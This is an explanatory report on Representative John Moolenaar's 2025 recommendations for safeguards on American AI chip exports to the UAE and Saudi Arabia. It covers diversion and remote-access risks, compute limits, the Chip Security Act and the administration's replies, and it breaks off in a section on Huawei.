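# John Moolenaar's demands for safeguards on the 2025 UAE and Saudi AI chip deals

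## What were the Gulf chip deals, and why did they raise fears about China?

In May 2025, during a tour of the Gulf, President Donald Trump announced agreements to send large numbers of advanced American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. These chips train and run AI systems, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee), feared that China could gain access to them through the Gulf. On June 27, 2025, he sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter with eight recommendations for such deals. He did not want to stop the deals, and he welcomed the UAE one provided that it came with "appropriate guardrails" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). His committee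 can investigate and recommend, but the Commerce Department decides whether to approve chip shipments.

### Export licences and the two routes to China

Advanced AI chips are "dual-use" goods, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Congress gave the president authority over exports of such goods in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that authority. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence for one of them depends on the reason for the control and the destination. An export licence is government permission to ship the item to a named buyer, and it can carry conditions. BIS also decides in advance whether to presume approval of applications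 for a given destination, judge them case by case, or presume denial, which some lawyers regard as an effective ban.

In 2023, the United States extended its China chip controls to countries including the UAE, out of concern that China might get chips through intermediaries, according to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025). Because of these controls, the May 2025 announcements did not by themselves allow any chips to ship. The deals needed the Commerce Department's approval under guidance that BIS issued that same week, as Axios reported in *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*.

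Congress gets no vote on these licences. For major arms sales, by contrast, the executive must notify Congress beforehand, usually by 30 days, and Congress can block the sale by passing a joint resolution. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counted about 300 attempts to use that power, none of which stopped a sale. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would create a similar procedure for AI chips, but only for "countries of concern" such as China and Russia, and it names neither Gulf state.

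China could benefit from a chip in Abu Dhabi in two ways. One is diversion, which means physically moving a controlled chip from its approved buyer or site to an unapproved one. This already happens. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025) reported that potentially 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and that American officials struggle to find out what happens to chips once they are overseas. The natural safeguards are regular reports of where each chip is, a technical way to check those reports, and a rule that the buyer must ask Washington before passing a chip on.

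None of that helps against remote access, which is the use of a chip's computing power over a network. If a Chinese company rented time in an Abu Dhabi data centre, trained a model there and downloaded the result, every chip would still be in its rack and a location check would find nothing wrong. The safeguard has to apply to the customer, so the operator must know who is renting, who is behind them and what they are running.

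Even people who worry about China disagree about how far to restrict those customers. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) would bar Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely and from any military or intelligence use. They would not ban them completely, because they think the United States gains from having Chinese firms depend on foreign cloud services, but they expected some defence hawks to want a complete ban.

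### The May 2025 announcements

There is an official version of the UAE deal and a reported one. On May 15, 2025, the US and UAE governments unveiled a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. According to the Department of Commerce release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 will build the campus on a 10-square-mile site and operate it with several American companies. The governments reserved its computing power for US hyperscalers (companies with very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google) and "approved cloud service providers". The UAE promised stringent measures against diversion, and both governments promised to improve checks on who uses the computing power. These commitments cover both routes in principle, but the release gives no details of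 inspections or penalties.

The UAE also committed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones.

Neither document gives a number of chips. The well-known figure of 500,000 a year comes from two anonymous sources familiar with the talks, quoted in a Reuters report that the Malay Mail (2025) carried. They described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips annually from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly 2030. G42 would receive 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies with data centres in the country, such as Microsoft and Oracle. The draft also required G42 to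 build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. The official wording is less strict, because financing somebody else's data centre would also count.

One of the Reuters sources also said that a working group, still to be set up, would define an advanced chip and settle the security requirements. If that is right, the negotiators had a figure for the chips before deciding how to protect them.

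The number of chips also understates the computing power G42 stood to get, because each generation of chips is more powerful than the last. Analysts therefore convert to a common unit, the Nvidia H100, an older chip. Sources told Hawkins and colleagues that G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027 could be enough for a single company to build the world's largest AI training cluster.

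The Saudi side consisted mostly of agreements between companies. On May 13 the administration announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The same day Humain, a new AI company that belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, published its chip orders:

- NVIDIA (2025) would supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips for a first supercomputer. Over five years Humain planned up to 500 megawatts of capacity and "several hundred thousand" Nvidia chips.
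- AMD (2025), Nvidia's main American rival, agreed with Humain to invest up to $10 billion over five years in another 500 megawatts, in computing centres stretching from Saudi Arabia to the United States.

Humain also reached an agreement with Amazon's cloud business that month. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption* describes the two companies' plan to spend more than $5 billion on an "AI Zone" with dedicated servers and training programmes. This was in addition to the $5.3 billion that Amazon was already spending on data centres in the kingdom.

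The plans still depended on export licences, and AMD listed export regulations and licensing requirements among the risks to its own plans. The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

The deals caused alarm partly because of their size. If the UAE received 500,000 chips a year and 4 per cent were diverted, that would be 20,000 chips, more than Humain's first order from Nvidia. The larger problem in May 2025 was that outsiders could not tell what would prevent this. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* listed the unresolved questions: who could use the data centres remotely, what physical and cyber security the United States would require, what compliance information it would receive, and how it could punish a violation.

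### The end of the diffusion rule

Until that week, limits had existed on paper. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described how the rule worked in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). A group of close allies could buy chips freely. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, would get an allocation. BIS would presume approval of licences until a country had used up its allocation, and then refuse them.

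Large cloud companies could apply for a separate status that let them build abroad without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. Companies headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of their chips there.

Under the rule, many hundreds of thousands of chips could still have reached the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculated that a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. American cloud companies could have brought in more. But the rule would have prevented so much computing power from being concentrated in one local company. G42's reported share was three to nearly five times its ceiling under the rule.

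The rule never took effect. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would issue a replacement later. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency objected that the rule would have stifled innovation and reduced dozens of friendly countries to "second-tier status". It published new guidance at the same time, including one document on preventing diversion and another on the use of advanced chips to train AI models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The administration was therefore aware of both routes. The older licence requirement for the UAE stayed in force, but the fixed ceilings were gone, and the UAE now had to negotiate how many chips it could have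 and on what terms.

### Why G42 was under suspicion

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, and the ruling family holds a stake in the company. This makes G42 very close to the government that promised to keep American chips safe. American officials and members of Congress had been uneasy about the company for well over a year before the deals.

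The fullest public statement of the case against G42 is a January 3, 2024 letter to Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, from Mike Gallagher, Moolenaar's predecessor as committee chair (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). Gallagher alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He singled out its work with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company under US export controls, and BGI, a genetics company some of whose subsidiaries the United States had already blacklisted. He also described a network of Emirati and Chinese companies around G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Gallagher asked Commerce to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

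Gallagher had already warned of both routes. He wrote that hardware from American suppliers could go to G42's affiliates in China, and that Huawei might obtain "advanced hardware and cloud computing services" through partners like G42. His evidence concerned relationships and came from press reports, corporate links and documents the committee had reviewed. He did not cite a case in which G42 had passed on a restricted chip, so the letter supports a claim about risk more strongly than one about what G42 had done.

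To reassure Washington, G42 then agreed under the Biden administration to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership that Microsoft announced in April 2024. The UAE government repeatedly promised to keep to the terms. But Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate entirely from China. G42 declined to comment for their article.

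The Emirati government gave a fuller answer after the 2025 deals. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington, promised a "Regulated Technology Environment" for Emirati organisations that buy controlled American technology, with regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. He also pointed out that the UAE already operates some of America's most sophisticated weapons. His commitments are more concrete than those in the May announcements, though their worth would depend on who did the audits and what the auditors were allowed to see.

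### Moolenaar's position before the deals

Moolenaar took over the Select Committee in April 2024, the month of the Microsoft announcement. On July 10 he and Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In the letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024), they accepted that Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology to G42 in the first phase of the partnership. They were worried about the second phase, which would involve exporting that technology, and wanted "significantly more robust national security guard rails" before it began. They also asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese state and of the risk that American technology would reach China, and wanted their committees to receive the results before any transfer. G42 had by then promised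 to break with Huawei, but the two chairmen wrote that it and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, which they did not name, including some that were working to evade US sanctions.

Six months later, on January 2, 2025, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, sent Raimondo a letter urging her to go ahead with the diffusion rule (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). They acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" about the draft's complexity, but wanted a global answer to what they called China's global circumvention. They cited a report that Chinese entities were using restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

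They also wanted conditions based on a country's ties to China rather than on the chips themselves. A country that hosted a Chinese military base, or had a comparable arrangement, would get no advanced American chips, and one that hosted Huawei's cloud infrastructure would face restrictions on receiving the weights of advanced closed models. The first condition could have mattered a good deal for the UAE. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy later suggested that Washington seek the "verifiable cancellation of any suspected Chinese military facilities" there.

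The same letter also contains the case for a Gulf deal. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi still had "serious concerns" about Microsoft and G42, but they agreed that foreign demand for American AI was a chance to draw companies and countries "out of Beijing's orbit". On this view, a chip sale is worthwhile if the buyer gives up enough of its relationship with China in return. Moolenaar's conditional support for the UAE deal in June 2025 was therefore consistent with his earlier position.

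The two men's first reactions to the Gulf deals were similar. Krishnamoorthi objected to possible chip sales with limited American oversight and asked for "strict national security safeguards", as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025). In a post on X that Hawkins and colleagues quoted on May 13, Moolenaar recalled that he had raised concerns about G42 the year before and called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" before more agreements went forward.

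## What exactly did Moolenaar ask for?

Moolenaar began with a general warning and followed it with a list of requests about six weeks later. On May 13, 2025, his committee wrote on X that the new chip deals "present a vulnerability for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to exploit", as *Trump’s Middle East AI Bet Sparks Security Concerns* reported that week. In his own post, Moolenaar called for guardrails before any more agreements and wrote that the United States must lead in AI, "but we must do it securely", according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* (2025). He did not say what the guardrails should be or who would verify them.

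Moolenaar gave the details in his June 27 letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published. He no longer asked the administration to wait. He praised the UAE deal, called his eight measures "recommendations" and hoped they would "prove helpful". He set no deadline and did not ask for a reply. He did not name Saudi Arabia, including it only implicitly among the "other partners" with whom the administration was pursuing similar agreements.

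Besides chip smuggling, Moolenaar feared that Chinese companies would build powerful models and then sell or leak them to others, and that such models could help terrorists without scientific training make biological weapons. He compared advanced chips to uranium. He argued that a long American lead would give the United States time to impose safeguards without China overtaking it. He therefore did not want any partner to become an independent centre of frontier AI development (work on models at or near the highest capability of their time), even if it never passed chips to China.

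In addition to his eight numbered requests, Moolenaar asked that any agreement leave Washington free to revise the terms as threats changed. This could matter as much as some of the eight, because the chips stay abroad for years after a licence is granted.

### Chips, customers and data-centre security

Moolenaar wanted location verification, a technical way to check that a chip is where its licence says it should be. The reported locations would be precise to the city or state, and manufacturers would have to tell the Commerce Department if anyone tampered with a chip or diverted it to China. The governments involved had already promised guarantees that would let the United States account for the chips' location and use, according to Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America’s tech future?*, but Moolenaar wanted evidence from the chips themselves.

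Moolenaar wanted to ban all Chinese companies and nationals from using advanced AI data centres containing American technology, whether in person or remotely. This goes further than Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who opposed a complete ban on remote access. The ban would be hard to enforce. Operators would have to find out who owned each customer, including any shell company or reseller, and the ban would cover a Chinese engineer living in Dubai as well as a military laboratory in Beijing. Auditors could compare identity records with usage logs if operators had to keep both.

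The same recommendation would keep Chinese-made chips and equipment out of these data centres. Moolenaar did not give a reason, but the obvious risks are spying and sabotage. This ban is easier to check because an inspector can go through the equipment room with an inventory.

He also asked for "robust" cyber, physical and personnel security at overseas sites, with tamper-evident cameras and monitoring of critical components, to stop hackers and insiders from stealing chips or models. He wanted these measures to apply to American-owned data centres as well. But he named no standard and no inspector, so an operator could call almost any arrangement robust.

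### Limits on computing power abroad

The reported limit for the UAE was 500,000 chips a year. Moolenaar wanted agreements to limit total computing power, or compute, instead.

Nvidia's specifications show how much difference this makes. The H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training AI models. The B200, from the next generation, can perform about 2,250 trillion. (Both are peak figures, without a shortcut called sparsity that doubles the advertised number.) So:

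- 500,000 H100s provide about 495 million trillion operations a second.
- 500,000 B200s provide about 1,125 million trillion, or 2.3 times as much.

Moolenaar did not propose a ceiling for the UAE or say whether it should be measured in chips or in compute. A limit of 500,000 chips would allow the UAE to import that many H100s or that many B200s. If the limit were the compute of 500,000 H100s, it could import only about 220,000 B200s. BIS could check a compute limit fairly easily, since it knows from licence applications which chips a buyer wants. But the two governments would first have to agree on the numerical precision at which to measure compute, because newer chips improve on older ones more at some precisions than at others.

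Moolenaar proposed two limits on where compute could be located. No American hyperscaler should have more than 49 per cent of its advanced compute overseas, and no single country without an American alliance treaty should host more than 10 per cent of the world's compute for training frontier models. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had such a treaty in June 2025. The first limit is close to the one the diffusion rule set for American companies, so Moolenaar was in effect asking Lutnick to restore part of a rule his department had just scrapped.

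An auditor could easily check the 49 per cent limit from company records, but checking the 10 per cent limit would require estimating the world total, including compute that Chinese companies use but do not disclose. Moolenaar also set a goal of "0%" of advanced American compute falling into Chinese hands, and left the administration to write the roadmap for reaching it.

Moolenaar also recommended that all frontier models be trained in the United States and that their weights remain under American physical and legal control, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model. This would protect against theft and stop a partner from becoming a rival centre of AI development. To check compliance, Washington would need operators to report large training runs, and would need some way to catch those who did not.

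Moolenaar's call for all frontier training to take place in the United States fits badly with his 10 per cent limit, which implies that some could take place in the UAE. The two could be compatible if the 10 per cent referred to chips that *could* train a frontier model but were doing something else, though that reading is a stretch because he wrote "used to train". Perhaps he meant the percentage as a fallback in case the administration allowed some training abroad, but he did not say so. Lutnick could have cited the letter in support of either a ban on frontier training in Abu Dhabi or a generous allowance for it.

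It is also unclear whether Gulf data centres could run the best American models, since a data centre needs a copy of a model's weights to run it. They could not if American "physical" control means that the weights must stay on American soil, but they could if an American company's locked server hall in Abu Dhabi is enough. The second reading seems more likely, since Moolenaar supported the deal, but a licence would have to make this explicit.

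### What partners would give in return

Two of the recommendations concern what partners would provide in return for access. Moolenaar wrote that rich partners such as the UAE could invest "dollar-for-dollar" in American infrastructure, while others could mine rare earths, build components or produce trusted hardware in place of China. This addresses the risk of data centres moving out of the United States and American dependence on Chinese suppliers. The UAE had already agreed to something similar in May. To judge compliance, Washington would have to decide whether to count investments that partners would have made anyway.

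Moolenaar also set political conditions, writing that countries that benefit from American AI "must choose sides". They would have to refuse Chinese military bases and military agreements with China, adopt export controls equivalent to American ones, and screen inbound and outbound investment. He was most specific about the UAE. He wanted to restrict its sovereign wealth funds and private investors from investing in China's AI and chip industries, and he singled out a China-focused fund that had passed from G42 to Lunate, a state-linked investment firm.

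Moolenaar had already asked the Biden administration for conditions on Chinese bases in January. The investment restriction addresses a gap in chip controls, because a country could guard every American chip and still finance China's own chipmakers. Export laws are public and easy to compare, but private investments are much harder to trace, especially when they pass through funds in other countries.

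### Differences between the letter and the press release

The House Select Committee on China summarised the eight recommendations in a press release issued the same day, *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025), but its summary changed several of them.

| Subject | Letter to Lutnick | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Compute overseas | At most 49% of each hyperscaler's advanced compute | At most 49% of all US advanced compute |
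| Countries that are not treaty allies | At most 10% of the world's frontier training compute in any one country | At most 10% of US advanced compute in all such countries together |
| Chinese access to data centres | No physical or remote access | No physical access |
| Political conditions | No Chinese bases or military agreements; matching export controls; investment screening | No Chinese bases or military agreements |

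A company could break the 49 per cent limit in the letter even if the United States met the 49 per cent limit in the press release. Suppose that the country has only two cloud companies. Company A has 100 units of compute, 60 of them abroad, and company B has 300 units, 10 of them abroad. Company A breaks the limit in the letter because 60 per cent of its compute is overseas, but the national share is 70 units out of 400, or 17.5 per cent, which is within the limit in the press release. The reverse cannot happen in this example, because if every company stays below 49 per cent, the total does too. The letter is therefore stricter for hyperscalers, although the national limit would also count compute that belongs to other kinds of company.

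The 10 per cent limit in the press release is tighter for the Gulf because it combines the countries' shares. If the UAE had 8 per cent of the relevant compute and Saudi Arabia had 6 per cent, each would pass separately but they would fail together. The two limits also use different totals. The total in the letter includes only compute for training frontier models, so a huge Abu Dhabi data centre that only ran finished models would count under the press release's version but not the letter's.

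The most important omission from the published summary is the ban on remote access. This was Moolenaar's only recommendation that dealt directly with Chinese companies renting chips, so the summary barely addressed one of the two routes to China. The committee may just have summarised carelessly. The letter is the better guide to what Moolenaar wanted, because he signed and sent it.

### The Chip Security Act

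Moolenaar took his location demand from the Chip Security Act, a bill he was already cosponsoring. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on May 9, 2025, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The House version followed on May 15, the day the American and Emirati governments unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led it with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) lists Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi among the House bill's original cosponsors.

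As introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Licensed exporters would also have had to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. Commerce would have studied further measures, such as tamper detection, and could have required them later.

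The Washington Examiner article describes how a check could work. Nvidia already builds a secret key into each chip, and a firmware update could let the chip communicate with "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip answers using its key, and the landmark times the round trip. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer reaches a landmark in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 60 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but not speed it up. One landmark isn't enough to determine whether a chip is in the UAE or Qatar, though several could narrow the area. A late answer may only mean that the network is busy, so it is a reason to send an inspector rather than proof of smuggling.

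The bill has since become less demanding. Huizenga's August 2025 amendment extended the deadline to one year (House Rules Committee, 2025). In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that lets Commerce choose among several "chip security mechanisms". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), these include facility inspections, statements by the companies, and location signals from the chips. The Act could therefore become law without requiring the technical check Moolenaar asked for, because Commerce could choose to rely on company statements.

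Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found another weakness in that version. The text calls for "periodic" audits, which would allow inspectors to announce their visits and give a smuggler time to move the evidence. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, proposes making inspections random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do. The point seems right, and Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations without a change to the bill.

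In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who has a vote on the bill and worked on its technical questions with Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, Newsroom America reported.

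Nvidia's own conduct weakens the objection. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the tool, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Nvidia puts G42 and Humain in that category, they will have to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, so it works at some scale, but that is only a fifth of what the UAE could reportedly import in a year. Nvidia has declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

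Some industry groups also feared that tracking would hurt American sales abroad. Companies that support the bill disputed this in a joint letter in June 2026, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters expect tracking to help sales, because Washington could more readily approve exports to countries such as Malaysia if it knew where the chips went. Moolenaar takes a similar view of the Gulf.

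The case for some kind of check has grown stronger since the deals. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that the company's latest systems weigh nearly two tons (The Hill). But in October 2026, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cited an estimate that smugglers had moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. On December 3, senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

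The Chip Security Act was close to passage by then but not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 on March 26, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In July it was due to be included in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). But Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wanted Congress to pass the defence bill without the chip measures, to avoid harming the industry.

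On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it.

Unlike the AI OVERWATCH Act, the March version of the Chip Security Act covers exports to any foreign country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If the one-year deadline stays in the bill, Commerce could wait until late 2027 to impose the requirement, and many of the chips bound for the Gulf could arrive before then.

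### The cloud-access bill

Moolenaar returned to the issue of remote access a year after the letter. On June 26, 2026, he and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced a bill to stop the Chinese Communist Party from reaching advanced chips through cloud platforms, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). The bill would require American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and determine whether certain foreign organisations are using American data centres to train AI models. It had no title or number when Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) described it four days later.

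The bill is narrower than the ban he had proposed to Lutnick. It deals with how American cloud companies identify customers and report misuse. It could help with a Chinese customer of Microsoft or Amazon, but apparently not with one who rented directly from G42 in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia may cover part of that gap. According to Stanciuc, the company said in November 2026 that it was applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to write them into law.

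## How did the administration answer the concerns?

Neither Lutnick nor the Commerce Department is known to have replied publicly to Moolenaar's June 27 letter, though the department may have answered him privately. Commerce did comment on a letter from other House Republicans, led by Mark Alford of Missouri, who wanted a less strict replacement for the diffusion rule. A spokesperson said officials looked forward to working with Congress on the issue, Semafor reported. In public, the administration answered its critics as a group, and it had made much of its case before Moolenaar sent his list.

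### Emirati promises and American operators

In May 2025, White House spokesperson Anna Kelly cited the UAE's "historic commitments" to align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion, and Lutnick spoke of "strong security guarantees", according to The Hill. Neither explained how anyone would verify compliance. The administration had not responded to requests for comment on the Saudi deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis* (2025).

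Lutnick was more specific at a Senate hearing on June 4, 2025. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, told him he feared that the United States would come to depend on computing power in the Middle East. Lutnick replied that more than half of compute had to be in America, and that the UAE had to invest in American data centres for an equal number of chips. Allies could buy chips only if approved American companies ran both the data centre and the cloud service connected to it. "So we control it while it's over there," he said, according to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. Three weeks later, Moolenaar asked for a 49 per cent limit on overseas compute and for matching investment, both of which Lutnick had already broadly endorsed.

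Lutnick's requirement for American operators would be a real safeguard, but it did not fit the reported deal, in which a fifth of the UAE's chips would go to G42. Commerce later approved purchases by G42 and Humain themselves, according to Air Freight News' *Statement on UAE and Saudi chip exports* (2025). Those approvals are hard to reconcile with his requirement unless American companies run the machines for the two companies. The official position may also have been looser than his testimony. In The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*, the Commerce and State Departments referred to "US-approved operators", a term that could include an Emirati operator approved by Washington.

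Having American companies operate the chips does not settle the remote access concern either. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that American companies have limited visibility into what their customers do with rented chips. They still preferred American operators, because the US government has more ways to act when an American company is responsible. They suggested turning favoured Gulf companies into joint ventures or American subsidiaries. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, doubted how much control the United States would have over equipment "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert", Axios reported.

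### The May 2025 guidance

The administration's most concrete answer on remote access was the guidance that BIS had issued on May 13. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, it consisted of three documents:

- One prohibited anyone, American or foreign, from using, selling or financing Huawei's Ascend AI chips.
- One stressed that export controls can apply when a chip seller, or an American who helps to train a model, knows that the model is for a company from China, Russia or another country under a US arms embargo.
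- One listed warning signs that a buyer may be planning to divert chips.

These documents worked by putting companies on notice, though they were not regulations. A seller who has read the warnings can less easily claim ignorance, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that "knowledge" can trigger a licence requirement for goods that would otherwise need none. An American cloud company in Abu Dhabi that learned it was training a model for a Beijing firm might therefore have to stop and apply for a licence. The guidance would do little if the Beijing firm rented through a shell company and the operator suspected nothing.

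Gulf shipments still needed the Commerce Department's approval, so the department could write stricter terms into each licence. But it later found that guidance was not enough. In June 2026 it moved to close a potential loophole for chips going to Chinese firms' overseas units, according to Reuters' *Senators blast Trump for allowing AI chips to be sent*. On November 16 it issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

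### Sacks and the two-ton racks

In June 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said critics talked as if chips could be smuggled out in a briefcase, when they were actually in server racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons. "They don't walk out doors," he said, and it was "very easy" to verify that they were where they should be, according to Alper (2025), in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*. In May, Jensen Huang had made the same point about weight, adding that buyers wanted to keep buying from Nvidia and so "monitor themselves, carefully".

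Sacks was right that checking is easy at a finished data centre with a known address, where an inspector with a list can count racks, but somebody has to send the inspector. That ease is a reason to require checks, as Moolenaar did, and Sacks himself spoke of "trust but verify" in January 2026, according to Combs's *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*. Checking may also cost more than he implied. In April 2026 Commerce asked Congress for money to add 290 export enforcement staff, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

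Smugglers can also divert servers before anyone installs them, rather than steal an assembled rack. Combs reported in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* that in March 2026 the Justice Department indicted Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others over an alleged scheme that sent "massive quantities of servers" to China.

Later reports have cast serious doubt on Huang's statement that there was "no evidence" of diversion. The Singapore company Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, and the Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Commerce reportedly began that investigation, and the investigation changed course after Nvidia contacted Commerce officials, according to a November 2026 letter from members of Congress that the Senate Banking Committee (2026)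 released. Lutnick has since agreed to testify, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026). This shows why a buyer's own monitoring is poor evidence against diversion, though it doesn't show that chips were diverted from the Gulf.

The weight of a rack also doesn't matter to a Chinese customer who rents it over the internet. Sacks came closest to answering that concern in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Combs reported that Sacks called the claims about diversion "bogus" and argued that Iran would hardly be attacking the UAE's data centres if they worked for Chinese customers. The attacks are weak evidence about who might rent computing power from G42, because Iran had reasons to attack American partners whoever their customers were. Just Security's *The Trump Administration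 Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the facilities Iran knocked out included Amazon's.

### Would the Gulf have turned to Huawei?

Sacks's larger argument was that whoever had the most customers would win the AI race, as Microsoft and Intel did in desktop computing in the 1990s. He said that Biden's limits would push countries "into the arms of China", and that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost".

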